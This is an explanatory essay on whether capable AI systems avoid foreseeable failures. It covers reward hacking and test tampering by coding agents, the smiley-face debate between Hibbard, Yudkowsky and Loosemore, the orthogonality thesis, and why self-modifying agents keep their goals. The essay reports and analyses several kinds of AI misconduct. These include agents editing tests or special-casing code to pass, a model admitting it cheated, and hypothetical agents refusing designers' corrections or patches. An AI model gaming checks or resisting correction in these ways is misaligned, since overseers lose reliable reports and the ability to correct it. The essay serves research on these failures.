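# Will a capable AI avoid failure modes its designers can already foresee?

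## The argument that a capable AI will avoid known failures

In AI safety research, a failure mode is a way a system can go wrong, such as gaming its score or trusting a wrong answer. A failure is foreseeable if the designers can describe it before it happens. Researchers have described many such failures. A common response is that these should not cause much worry, because an AI that reasons at least as well as its designers will also foresee the problems and avoid them. Whether this is right affects how much designers must fix themselves and how much they can leave to the AI.

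### Models, agents and rewards

Most of the systems in question are large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build them in stages. During pre-training, the model learns general patterns from its data. Post-training then refines it, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often calculate the score by checking the answer.

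An AI agent is a model with additional software that lets it use tools, edit files and take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, uses "aim" in a sense that doesn't require desire. A chess computer, for example, aims at checkmate because it calculates which moves lead there and picks them. In this sense, an agent's actual goal is whatever its code or training made it pursue. Its intended goal is what its designers wanted it to pursue.

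Coding agents show how a training score can differ from what designers want. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual training arrangement, in which the agent receives a copy of a software project and a description of a problem. Its reward depends on a hidden suite of tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. The designers want working software, but the score measures only whether the tests pass. Getting a high score in a way the task's author did not intend is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reproduced the pattern in simple simulated environments, where training directly on the visible score reliably raised it while a hidden measure of safe performance failed to improve and sometimes fell.

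Tampering with tests is a well-documented form of reward hacking. Some popular coding benchmarks run their tests on the project files the agent leaves behind, and *Truthgate* (2026) points out that a cheating agent controls those files. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with no honest solution, leading models often passed anyway. Some edited the tests, while others redefined equality so that a comparison came out true or wrote code that treated the tested cases differently.

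### The argument and the steps inside it

A careful version of the argument does not claim that a capable AI never errs. It covers only failures that people have already described, and it runs as follows:

1. The designers can describe a certain failure before the system shows it.
2. The system reasons at least as well as its designers and has access to what they wrote, so it can describe the failure too.
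3. The failure would set back the goal that the system pursues.
4. A capable agent that can foresee a setback to its goal, and has a way around it, takes the way around.
5. Therefore the system will avoid the failure.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, defend a related philosophical argument. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has, from general intelligence, which covers the full range of human cognitive abilities. A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals, and they ask why its insight would not extend that far. They also list four ways it might fall short. The system might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but not disposed to. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon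 instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent system would certainly be able to reflect and would act on whatever goals it had. He leaves open how often it would reflect, but argues that it would rarely revise its goals.

The argument about known failures needs a similar division. Its second premise is that the agent knows about the failure, and its third is that the agent is motivated to avoid it. The fourth premise combines three separate abilities, although it looks like a truism about capable agents. The agent must predict that it is prone to the failure (self-prediction), notice the failure when it occurs (recognition), and be able to correct it (repair).

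Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a billing program that gets due dates wrong in leap years. The agent can edit every file in the project, including the tests, and its training text included many discussions of test tampering.

Knowing about the failure is the easiest step here, because it was documented before training. An agent that didn't know about it might edit a failing test simply because programmers in its training data often edit tests. The agent would not know about a failure that researchers first described after its training data ended, unless someone told the agent about it or the agent looked it up.

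Motivation depends on what training rewarded. Cold Takes compares two rules that a model might learn from a human judge: answer honestly, or give whatever answer the judge will think correct. Both do equally well when the judge is right, but the second does better when the judge is wrong. For the billing program, the two rules are "fix the dates" and "make the tests pass". They score the same when the tests are correct and the agent can't edit them, but the rule about tests can score higher when a test is faulty or editable. An agent that has learned that rule may know all about tampering and still have no reason to avoid it, because tampering achieves its actual goal.

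Even an agent with the right goal may be prone to tamper, say after eleven honest attempts have failed and training has made editing the failing test a likely next move. If the agent forecast this about itself, it could take precautions early, such as asking the company to lock the test files or setting a limit on attempts after which it would report that it was stuck. It will do neither if it classes tampering as a problem of other, weaker models. Researchers can check self-prediction by comparing a model's forecast of its behaviour with what it then does. A related measure is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated model completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success.

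An AI may find it hard to recognise a known failure in its own work, because a bad edit can look like routine maintenance. For example, a coding agent finds a test that expects an invoice dated 29 February, payable in 30 days, to fall due on 30 March. The program gives 31 March. The agent concludes that the test is out of date, changes the expected date to 31 March and notes that it has "corrected an outdated test". Programmers regularly correct outdated tests, often rightly. But 30 March was the correct date, so the agent has tampered with a valid test, which it would condemn in any general discussion of the subject.

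If it does notice, it has to restore the test, find the real fault and tell the company what happened. An agent that is weak at repair might restore the test and then add a line that returns 30 March for that one invoice. The test would pass, but other leap-year invoices would still be wrong. Even successful repairs may not last. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested agents repeatedly on tasks they had previously got wrong. When an agent fixed a mistake by simply retrying, 52.4% of the fixes held through a second encounter and 42.9% through a third. A method that has the agent draw a lesson from each mistake raised those figures to 76.9% and 67.3%.

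### Five steps at 90%

If each of the five steps holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all five hold is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. For the whole chain to hold 90% of the time, each step would have to hold about 98% of the time. Long tasks lower the probability further because they offer many chances to fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to long runs and shows that, with 99% reliability at each step, the chance of a run with no errors falls below one half at 69 steps.

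Multiplying the five 90% figures to get 59% does not require the steps to be independent, provided each 90% is the rate at which a step holds in cases where the earlier steps have held. An experiment that tests one step in isolation does not measure that rate. If each 90% is instead a rate across all cases, the chain can hold anywhere from 50% of the time, when no two steps fail in the same case, to 90%, when all five fail in the same cases.

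There are reasons to expect the steps to depend on one another, which could raise or lower the total. A model that understands tampering well enough to describe it probably also has a better chance of recognising it, which raises the total. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models became more likely to err after their own earlier errors had appeared in the record of the task, which lowers it. Using larger models did not remove this effect, at least among models that answer without a separate stage of reasoning. An agent can also succeed without completing every step. If it recognised every bad edit before saving it, it would not need to predict that it was prone to such edits, and outside checks can catch errors the agent misses. The 59% figure therefore illustrates how five fairly reliable steps can combine into an unreliable process, and should not be read as an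 estimate for any real system.

### Knowing, wanting and succeeding

People who rely on the argument often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that the AI will know of the failure, that it will want to avoid it, and that it will succeed in avoiding it. A model that can explain, when asked, why test tampering is wrong gives evidence for the first claim but little evidence for the other two. *Coding or Cheating?* reports that some models can realise they are inside a sandboxed benchmark (a sealed-off test environment) and still go on exploiting it. Knowledge did not prevent the behaviour in those cases, which the paper attributes to a shortcut learned in training environments that leak the answer.

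*SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking in coding agents by the gap between their scores on visible tests and their scores on held-out tests. Stronger models have smaller gaps, though even the strongest retain one. This supports the argument that a capable AI will avoid known failures. But *SpecBench* attributes the smaller gaps to stronger models being better at working out what the specification and visible tests are meant to capture, and so writing better software. Models could gain that skill without foreseeing reward hacking or taking steps against it.

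### Two standards of error

"Failure" is ambiguous because an act can be a failure by the AI's own standards or by its designers' standards. For example, an agent's actual goal might be to make the tests pass. If it tampers with the tests and gets away with it, it has failed by the designers' standards but not by its own. If its tampering crashes the test suite, it has failed by both. If it overlooks an easy chance to tamper and fixes the program honestly but gets a lower score, it has failed by its own standards but done what the designers wanted.

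On a common definition, intelligence bears directly on only one of these standards, the AI's own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that scientists from companies and universities helped to write, defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish goals", with no restriction on which goals. A more intelligent AI should therefore make fewer errors by its own standards. Häggström gives the example of a system whose sole goal is to win games of Go. Müller and Cannon suggest that such a system might come to realise that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström answers that for this system "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so the statement is false by the system's standard, and greater intelligence would help the system avoid believing it. This reply depends on the assumption that no standard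 of value exists apart from the agent's goal, which Häggström treats as open to challenge.

The argument's third premise therefore holds for some failures but not others. Almost any agent has reason to avoid losing its files or miscalculating a date. But it has reason to avoid reward hacking only if its actual goal matches the intended one. Bill Hibbard, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Loosemore have disagreed about whether understanding the intended goal would make the agent's actual goal match it.

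### What designers can leave to the AI

If the argument holds, designers can concentrate on problems nobody has thought of and leave the known ones to the system. In an online discussion with fellow AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo gave a version of this hope as a reason for optimism about aligning very capable AIs: "at a certain point AIs will be doing most of the work". According to the Singapore Consensus, developers already use AI systems to automate major parts of safety and oversight inside their companies.

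A commenter on the essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* expects humans, and later AIs, to do fairly well at spotting catastrophic failures of capability and fixing them one by one, because the fixes make the AI more useful. That incentive is strong, but it works best on failures that someone notices. The commenter expects the remaining failures to be ones that nobody can anticipate or fix, and also expects each year without a disaster to make some people less careful.

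Yudkowsky recommends that designers look for problems in advance instead of waiting for them to appear. The main reason, according to *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, is that some problems may appear only after a change of context. The AI behaves well until it reaches some threshold of ability, and then behaves less well. In some of these cases the AI has formed no bad intention before the threshold, so even a perfect view of its earlier reasoning would not reveal the problem. Designers cannot catch such a problem by observing the weaker system, so they can only look for it through analysis beforehand.

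The entry anticipates the complaint that this programme is too pessimistic and too far from reality to produce good ideas. It answers that people have repeatedly been too optimistic, and that a single real case of an AI turning on its makers once it is strong enough would justify looking ahead. That answer is stronger on how harmful it would be to be wrong than on how often the predictions will be right. Arbital concedes that many of the problems have no explicit model, and without one it is hard to tell a well-founded worry from a poor one.

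Waiting also has a problem that does not depend on a sudden threshold. Cold Takes argues that when developers penalise the deception they catch, they may be training the system to avoid only the deception that people would notice. A coding agent that loses reward whenever a reviewer spots an edited test could learn to leave the tests alone or to write special-case code that reviewers miss. If the argument from capability is right, both kinds of cheating will fade as agents improve. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the edited tests could disappear while the special cases become harder to find, and for some time the company with the billing program would see little difference between the two outcomes.

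## Whether an AI that understands its designers' intentions will follow them

A coding agent may have learned to pursue passing tests even if it knows its employer wants working software. Years before such agents existed, researchers argued about whether a far more capable AI could fully understand what its designers meant and still have a different goal. Much of that argument grew out of an example about smiles.

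### The smiley-face example

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make powerful machines care about people. Designers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recogniser into more intelligent machines as a fixed source of reward, so that they would learn to make people happy.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a goal it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Two years later, in a draft book chapter, he used the example to criticise Hibbard's proposal. If the recogniser put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human, the AI would still seem to work well during development, because pleasing people would be its only way to get smiles. Once it could rearrange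 matter on a large scale, it would fill the galaxy with the pictures.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called Yudkowsky's scenario contradictory because its AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a smiley face from a human one. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he added that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people), it would recognize human expressions better than we do. His reply is an early version of the argument that a capable AI will avoid known failures, because a system more intelligent than people would also see that smiley faces are the wrong result.

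Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Magical Categories* that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone else would wish. A program can tell two images apart by comparing them pixel by pixel, but it needs information that neither image contains to decide which one counts as a smile. He imagines an AI that has learned from a few labelled pictures, with human smiles marked positive and frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative. The AI later comes across molecular smiley faces. The rules "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all its training labels.

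Any feasible set of examples fits very many concepts besides the one the designers intended. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images. Each image can fall inside or outside a concept, so there are 2 to the power of 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible concepts. Which one the AI adopts depends on how it generalises, and it may not generalise as its designers do.

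Yudkowsky tells a story, which he says may not be true, about a neural network that the US Army trained to detect camouflaged tanks. The network correctly classified even the photographs that the researchers had held back for testing, but it failed in the Pentagon's own trials. All the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without came from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In a mailing-list reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that a network the size of a galaxy would have done the same with the same photographs, and that only someone who already knew the army wanted to detect tanks would call the result stupid.

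Later in the exchange, Hibbard (2006) accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" described what he needed better than "recognise". But he thought an AI could learn to do this, because people agree about most classifications and agree overwhelmingly that a molecular smiley face is not a human. In a revised design from 2004, the AI would keep learning what happiness looks like, with human agreement as its reward. Hibbard also argued to Yudkowsky that if learning from rewards can produce intelligence, it can produce human concepts too, and that if it cannot produce intelligence, the system is no threat.

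This is a good answer to whether the AI could learn the concept, but it doesn't settle what goal the AI would have. Yudkowsky replied that an AI rewarded for agreement might manufacture tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" He argued in *Magical Categories* that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough, because the AI could satisfy that concept by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles.

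Hibbard later conceded part of this, writing in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that his 2001 proposal might cause an AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness. Suppose an AI rates a possible future *f* by asking a simulated person for a score between 0 and 1. If the simulated person has the values they would hold in that future, the score is *u*<sub>future</sub>(*f*), and the AI can raise it by making people easier to please. Hibbard replaces it with *u*<sub>present</sub>(*f*), the score that the person would give with today's values. Altering people doesn't raise this score, because today's values are already fixed. This removes a foreseeable failure, but it relies on a human designer, rather than the AI, to notice the problem and choose a formula that prevents it.

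### Loosemore's Maverick Nanny

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sided with Hibbard and tried to explain why such scenarios seem plausible. The title refers to Gary Marcus's suggestion in *The New Yorker* that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, had published a similar scenario in which an AI rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore points out that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposes the same thing.

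He traces the scenarios to an assumed design that he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores knowledge as symbols, each standing for something in the world. It combines the symbols into statements with degrees of truth and derives further statements by fixed rules. Its goals are also statements, which it breaks into subgoals. It chooses the actions with the highest expected utility, a measure of how desirable it considers the likely results.

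According to Loosemore, people who write about this kind of AI also assume, usually without saying so, a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". The system may reach uncertain conclusions, with probabilities attached. But once it has reached one, it cannot consider the possibility that its own reasoning has gone wrong, even when its builders show it evidence. His argument against the Doctrine runs as follows:

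1. A superintelligent system would know that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short.
2. When the Nanny's programmers protest that the drip is not what they meant, they give it evidence of just such an error.
3. The Doctrine obliges it to go ahead anyway.
4. No coherent intelligence could tolerate this conflict between its knowledge and its behaviour.
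5. The system would therefore detect the conflict and modify itself to remove the Doctrine.

Loosemore expects the AI to turn itself into what he calls a swarm relaxation intelligence, in which large numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A single element need not represent anything. Goals are spread through the same network, so one badly worded goal statement cannot override everything else the system knows. He says about seven billion human minds already work this way, while no logical AI has reached the human level.

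The modified system would also protect its "checking code", which compares its goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered such code in 2011 and thought it an extremely good idea, but he warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore objects that an AI required to check with its programmers before acting would have to ask them before doing this. Loosemore is right about an AI that needs permission for every action, while Yudkowsky is right that rewiring would be an effective strategy for an AI designed to maximise satisfaction.

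### Fallible reasoning and mistaken goals

Loosemore's argument depends on whether an AI that knows its reasoning is fallible therefore has a reason to doubt its goal. The Nanny might be wrong about what dopamine does, or about whether the drip is the best way to meet its goal. It has good reason to look for both kinds of error, because either would make it achieve less of its goal. The programmers' protest, by contrast, shows that the Nanny's goal differs from the one they intended, which matters to the Nanny only if it is trying to do what they intended.

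Loosemore defended the paper in an online discussion, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, where one participant proposed "goal infallibility" as a better name for the Doctrine. The participant compared two versions of the Nanny. The first aims to make human brain chemistry resemble a recorded sample. It might take advice about how to do this, but arguments about true happiness or human rights would be irrelevant to its goal. The second aims to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy. They could change its behaviour by convincing it that it had misunderstood them, but no argument would persuade it to listen to all of humanity instead.

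Another participant noticed that the Doctrine could mean either that an AI does something foolish because it thinks the act is correct, or that it realises the act is foolish and does it anyway. Loosemore saw little difference but said he had meant something very close to the second. The contradiction in his paper is much clearer on the first reading, since a system cannot consistently know that it makes mistakes and treat every conclusion as beyond doubt. An AI that knows its programmers object and carries on has no inconsistent beliefs, and its act is sensible given its own goal, even though it is foolish given theirs.

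In the same discussion, Loosemore gave a more practical argument. He agreed that certain planning systems would behave like the Nanny, but he expected them to behave incoherently throughout their development and so never learn enough about the world to outsmart anyone. This argument is convincing for a system that misreads everything, but weaker for Yudkowsky's smile-maximiser, which does well at everything its developers can observe because, for a long time, pleasing people and producing smiles require the same actions.

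Loosemore also suggested giving no goal a special final status and relying on many contextual constraints to guide the system. Someone could build an AI that way, but the constraints would still have to favour what the designers want, and his human examples do not show that they would. A MIRI research agenda, quoted in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), notes that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure for reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. The comparison is loose, because natural selection has no real intentions and cannot object. Still, humans, who are Loosemore's own examples of such systems, can understand the process that shaped them without adopting its goals.

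His prediction that the AI will repair itself has the same gap. An AI that redesigns itself judges the new design by its current goals, so it may keep a goal that its designers consider a mistake.

### The case that understanding is not enough

Rob Bensinger, who later joined MIRI, replied to Loosemore in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". (Loosemore had made an earlier version of his case by then.) Bensinger compares a superintelligent AI to a genie that understands a wish perfectly. Barnett quotes the central passage, which concerns an AI that starts as a simple "seed" and improves itself. The argument has these steps:

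1. The programmers must give the seed some criteria for making decisions before it is intelligent enough to help them.
2. They do not fully understand human values at that point, so the criteria will probably contain mistakes.
3. Everything the AI later does, including its changes to itself, follows from those criteria.
4. The grown AI will understand what the programmers really wanted, but nothing in its criteria tells it to act on that understanding.
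5. It will therefore carry out the flawed criteria, knowing that they are flawed by its programmers' standards.

Programmers could tell a seed AI to adopt good values as soon as it can understand them, but Bensinger answers that they would have to code this instruction too, with a test for which values are good, and that a slightly inaccurate test would send the AI towards the wrong values. Barnett points out that people often misread the title of Bensinger's essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". The genie cares a great deal about the objective it was given, but not about what the programmers intended.

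Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Ghosts in the Machine* that all of a program's decisions come from a chain of causes that begins with its original code. As he told Hibbard, nobody hands the AI its code to look over, because "The AI *is* the code." He applies this to the common idea that an AI able to edit its own code would simply remove any constraints on it. That decision would need a cause in the system, and so would a decision to overlook a programmer's mistake and do what the programmer meant. Without such a cause, the AI will do neither.

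Loosemore replies that this needs no ghost, since one part of a program can check another. That is true, and Yudkowsky does not deny it. He shows that a helpful interpretation needs a cause inside the system, but not whether a particular design or training method will supply one.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents ..." A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any goal, including counting grains of sand or making paperclips, so being very good at the search does not determine which goal it serves. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that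 urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

A critic could object that enough intelligence brings moral knowledge, and that moral knowledge motivates. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate action without a desire. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume, however, because a highly intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might become extremely good at planning without ever acquiring those beliefs.

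The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. It rules out the claim that every sufficiently intelligent AI would follow its designers' intentions, but it does not show how often a given training method would produce one that does not. It also allows for agents with goals about their own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. An AI that wanted to have whatever goals its designers intended would be another such agent, but designers would need some way to produce it.

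### Pointing the goal at what the AI already understands

Bensinger assumes that an AI gets its criteria before its understanding. But language models first learn a great deal about what people mean and want from pre-training on human text, and developers then train them to act as assistants or agents.

Herd (2023), in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, proposes that designers point an AI's motivation at a concept it has already learned. The title comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who used Loosemore's phrase in a public debate about AI risk. She was discussing an AI that is asked to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans as the source of emissions. She called it a fallacy to imagine that a machine smarter than people in every respect would lack the common sense to know why they had asked. Herd agrees with her opponents that knowing what people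 want is different from wanting it, but he thinks designers can connect the two in the way he proposes.

He suggests that earlier writers overlooked this because they expected an AI's abilities to jump suddenly and unpredictably, which would make it reckless to let a system learn anything before giving it safe goals. Herd argued in 2023 that deep networks, at least below the human level, improve predictably enough for developers to stop training partway. By then the system would understand something of human values but not yet be dangerous, and the developers could use that understanding to set its goal.

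Reinforcement learning from human feedback already works somewhat like this. People judge a limited number of a model's responses, and training can generalise from those judgements to a complicated set of preferences because the model's concepts are already well formed. Herd does not consider the method promising by itself. He prefers a plan for agents built around language models. Developers would write an agent's top-level goals in ordinary language, and the agent would interpret them using everything it knows. Choosing the wording would still be difficult.

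He also describes a plan by Steve Byrnes for more brain-like systems, which have a "critic" that assigns value to whatever the system is considering. The developers pause training and get the system to think about a concept, such as human flourishing. They find which units become active and set those units' connections to the critic so that it values the concept highly. The system should then prefer plans that it associates with human flourishing.

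Herd calls these plans sketches and expects them to produce only an initial, loose match with human values under conditions like those of training. He leaves open whether the match would survive further learning, self-modification or unfamiliar circumstances. Designers could also point at the wrong concept, such as what people will approve of instead of what they want. This is a milder form of Yudkowsky's problem of the smiles, because the designers have to pick out one concept from those the model already has, many of them human ones. That should be much easier than picking one from every possible division of images.

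### Whether language models refuted the older worry

Barnett used GPT-4 to argue that MIRI's researchers should now consider alignment easier than they once thought. His argument concerned value identification, the problem of producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as a person would. He did not claim that the researchers had predicted AI would fail to understand human values. An AI that understood those values might still lie about them or stay silent, so understanding alone would not provide such a function. Because GPT-4 gives sensible answers to ethical questions and generally does what people intend, Barnett concluded that it was probably on the way to an adequate solution.

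He also collected evidence that MIRI had thought this would be hard. In 2016 Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse gets an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

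In the replies that Barnett quotes, MIRI staff argued that making an AI care about human values is harder than making it understand them. Soares remembered people arguing that an AI could of course learn the concept of value by reading Wikipedia and observing some humans, "but the hard bit is in making it care". He had long thought that most of the alignment problem was pointing powerful cognition at any target at all, and that choosing the target was a much smaller part. MIRI had also warned in its research agenda that a system intelligent enough to work out its designers' intended goals would not pursue them unless someone deliberately built it to. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people in general science.

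That surprise matters for Herd's proposal because it means the understanding arrived while designers could still use it. The older picture was wrong on this point. One later reviewer of Barnett's essay recalled that in 2007 it had seemed impossible to extract even approximate human values safely, because a superintelligence could have done it but nobody could have trusted one to.

It is less clear how much a rating function helps. People could already rate outcomes, though a model can do so far more cheaply and at a scale that suits training. It is harder to keep the ratings accurate when a capable AI searches for whatever scores highest. GPT-4's good answers to ordinary ethical questions are little evidence that the ratings would stay accurate, because such a search would tend to find strange cases like the molecular smiley face, where a small error in the ratings would matter most.

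A year later, Barnett regretted the essay's framing and restated its main idea more simply. He wrote that around 2015 many people expected designers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly to harmful extremes, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user means them. His point concerns what the models do as well as what they understand, so the reply that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it does not refute the claim.

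### Goals that nobody wrote by hand

Bensinger's genie and Loosemore's logical AI both have goals that a programmer wrote down. Today's language models are instead trained by adjusting the strengths of a great many connections, and no line of code contains the model's final goal.

Bensinger's argument therefore does not apply to these models as it stands. Developers no longer have to specify human values before the system knows anything about them, and models generally do not handle everyday requests like an over-literal genie. The smiley-face argument holds up better because it was always about a trained system. More than one goal can fit the same set of labels or scores, and those goals may lead to different behavior only in situations that training did not include.

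Those who side with Hibbard and Loosemore must concede that understanding its designers' intentions has not been enough to make an AI follow them. Neural networks are much closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical AI, because their knowledge and goals are spread across many elements that have no clear meaning individually. Yet they still tamper with tests. OpenAI's o3 model did so and then admitted that it had cheated. Loosemore also predicted that a system would redesign itself if it noticed a conflict between its behavior and its designers' intentions. This is harder to judge, since models do not usually control their own training.

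Designers may also need to achieve less than either side assumed. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI need not want the same long-term outcomes as people, and that it mainly needs to reject options for rogue behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, even if its reasons are not very human. The essay acknowledges that this does not answer every standard concern. As a small-scale example, the billing company described earlier could use an agent that refuses to edit tests without permission. Even if the agent were quite sure that the test expecting 30 March was out of date, it would leave the test alone and ask.

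## Which flaws an AI would correct when it improves itself or builds a successor

An AI that could rewrite its own code or design its successor could remove many of its flaws without help from its designers. It would have to find those flaws using the goals and beliefs it already had. Some would be easy to find this way, but others would distort the standard the AI used to look for them.

### The rule for adopting a change

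Suppose an agent has a utility function *U*, which gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable the agent considers it. The agent is considering a change *m* to itself, such as a new theory of physics or a new goal. If it acts on its present goal, it adopts the change only if

E[*U* | *m*] > E[*U* | no *m*]

Here E is the expected value, the average of *U* over the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the agent gives each one. Both sides use the agent's present utility function, beliefs and decision rule (its method of choosing between options).

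Suppose an AI's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. It has a mistaken theory of how steel behaves, and it expects to make 60 million clips. It does not yet know the right theory, but its predictions keep failing, and it expects that a version of itself with better physics would make 100 million, so it adopts the correction. Its designers then ask it to adopt human values. The AI predicts that its new self would use most of the steel for bridges and hospitals and make only 10 million clips, so it refuses. Understanding human values better would not change this decision, because it would only make the forecast more exact.

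Two agents with different goals can also judge the same change differently. Suppose a coding agent could install a patch that stops it from editing tests. Over 100 jobs without the patch, it expects the tests to pass 98 times and the software to work 90 times. With the patch, it expects the tests to pass and the software to work in the same 92 jobs. An agent whose actual goal is working software would install the patch because two more programs would work, but an agent whose actual goal is passing tests would refuse it because six fewer jobs would pass.

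### Flaws that look sound to the AI that has them

The paperclip maker corrected its theory of steel because it let failed predictions count against the theory. How much a failed prediction counts depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. If the prior is faulty, the agent will still use it to judge any proposed replacement, so the fault may seem reasonable to the agent.

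For example, in a trick philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises the AI 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips in exchange for its factory, which would otherwise make 100 million (10<sup>8</sup>). The AI assigns the promise a prior probability of 10<sup>-10</sup>, so the offer is worth 10<sup>10</sup> expected clips and the AI should accept. Its designers think a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup> is more reasonable, which makes the offer worth far less than one clip. They propose a patch that would make the AI ignore such promises. The AI rejects the patch because, by its own prior, it would expect to end up with nearly ten billion fewer clips.

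In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) calls a property reflectively consistent if an AI that has it would choose to keep it when modifying itself. When several rival versions of a property all meet this condition, they form a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, and self-improvement will not move the AI from one version to another. The standard example is the utility function. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and objects to them now. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that would make it like Gandhi for a similar reason.

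Yudkowsky thinks priors and decision theories behave similarly. Suppose a machine scans an agent and predicts whether it will take only a sealed box or also take a second box containing a thousand clips. The machine puts a million clips in the sealed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the second box. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, so an agent that follows it takes both boxes, because its choice can't change a prediction already made. If the agent expects a scan tomorrow, it gains by modifying itself today to leave the thousand clips after that scan. But it gains nothing by changing how it responds to a scan that took place yesterday, so it still takes both boxes in that case. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned anything about its situation, so an agent that follows it leaves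 the thousand clips in both cases. According to Yudkowsky, the modified causal agent and the updateless agent both seem to be reflectively consistent, so neither would adopt the other's rule, even if its designers thought its own rule was a mistake.

Yudkowsky contrasts these properties with failures that one could expect a self-improving AI to correct as it got better at understanding the world, because they would hinder almost any goal. For example, an AI might have trouble with general relativity, lose to people at poker or crash when it sees a picture of a dolphin. He gives this contrast as a reason why MIRI studies decision theory and not computer vision. It shows which failures an AI has a motive to fix, but not how likely any particular AI is to start with a bad prior or decision theory.

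### Why an agent would keep its goal

A real AI might begin with no explicit utility function. Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference transcript, that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would work out what its goals were and state them clearly, so that later versions of itself would serve the same goals. It would also remove inconsistencies in its preferences. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. A system with preferences like these could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without improving its position by its own standards. If it found such a loop, it would have reason to remove it, provided the repair did not use too many resources.

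Omohundro expects an AI to protect its goals from most changes. He imagines an agent that loves books and picks up the goal of burning them from a malicious arsonist. By its original standard this would be about the worst thing that could happen, so an agent that could foresee it would guard its goal carefully. He allows a few exceptions. An AI might delete parts of a very large utility function to save storage if it never expected to use them. In a conflict, it might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its opponents to deter an attack. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In all these cases, the agent accepts the change because it serves the agent's present goal.

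Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematics. At each step their agent chooses an action and also chooses the policy or utility function that it will have at the next step. They let it make any change to itself at any time, which is more freedom than a real system would have. The agent adds up the utility it expects at each future step, multiplying each step by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) once more than the step before:

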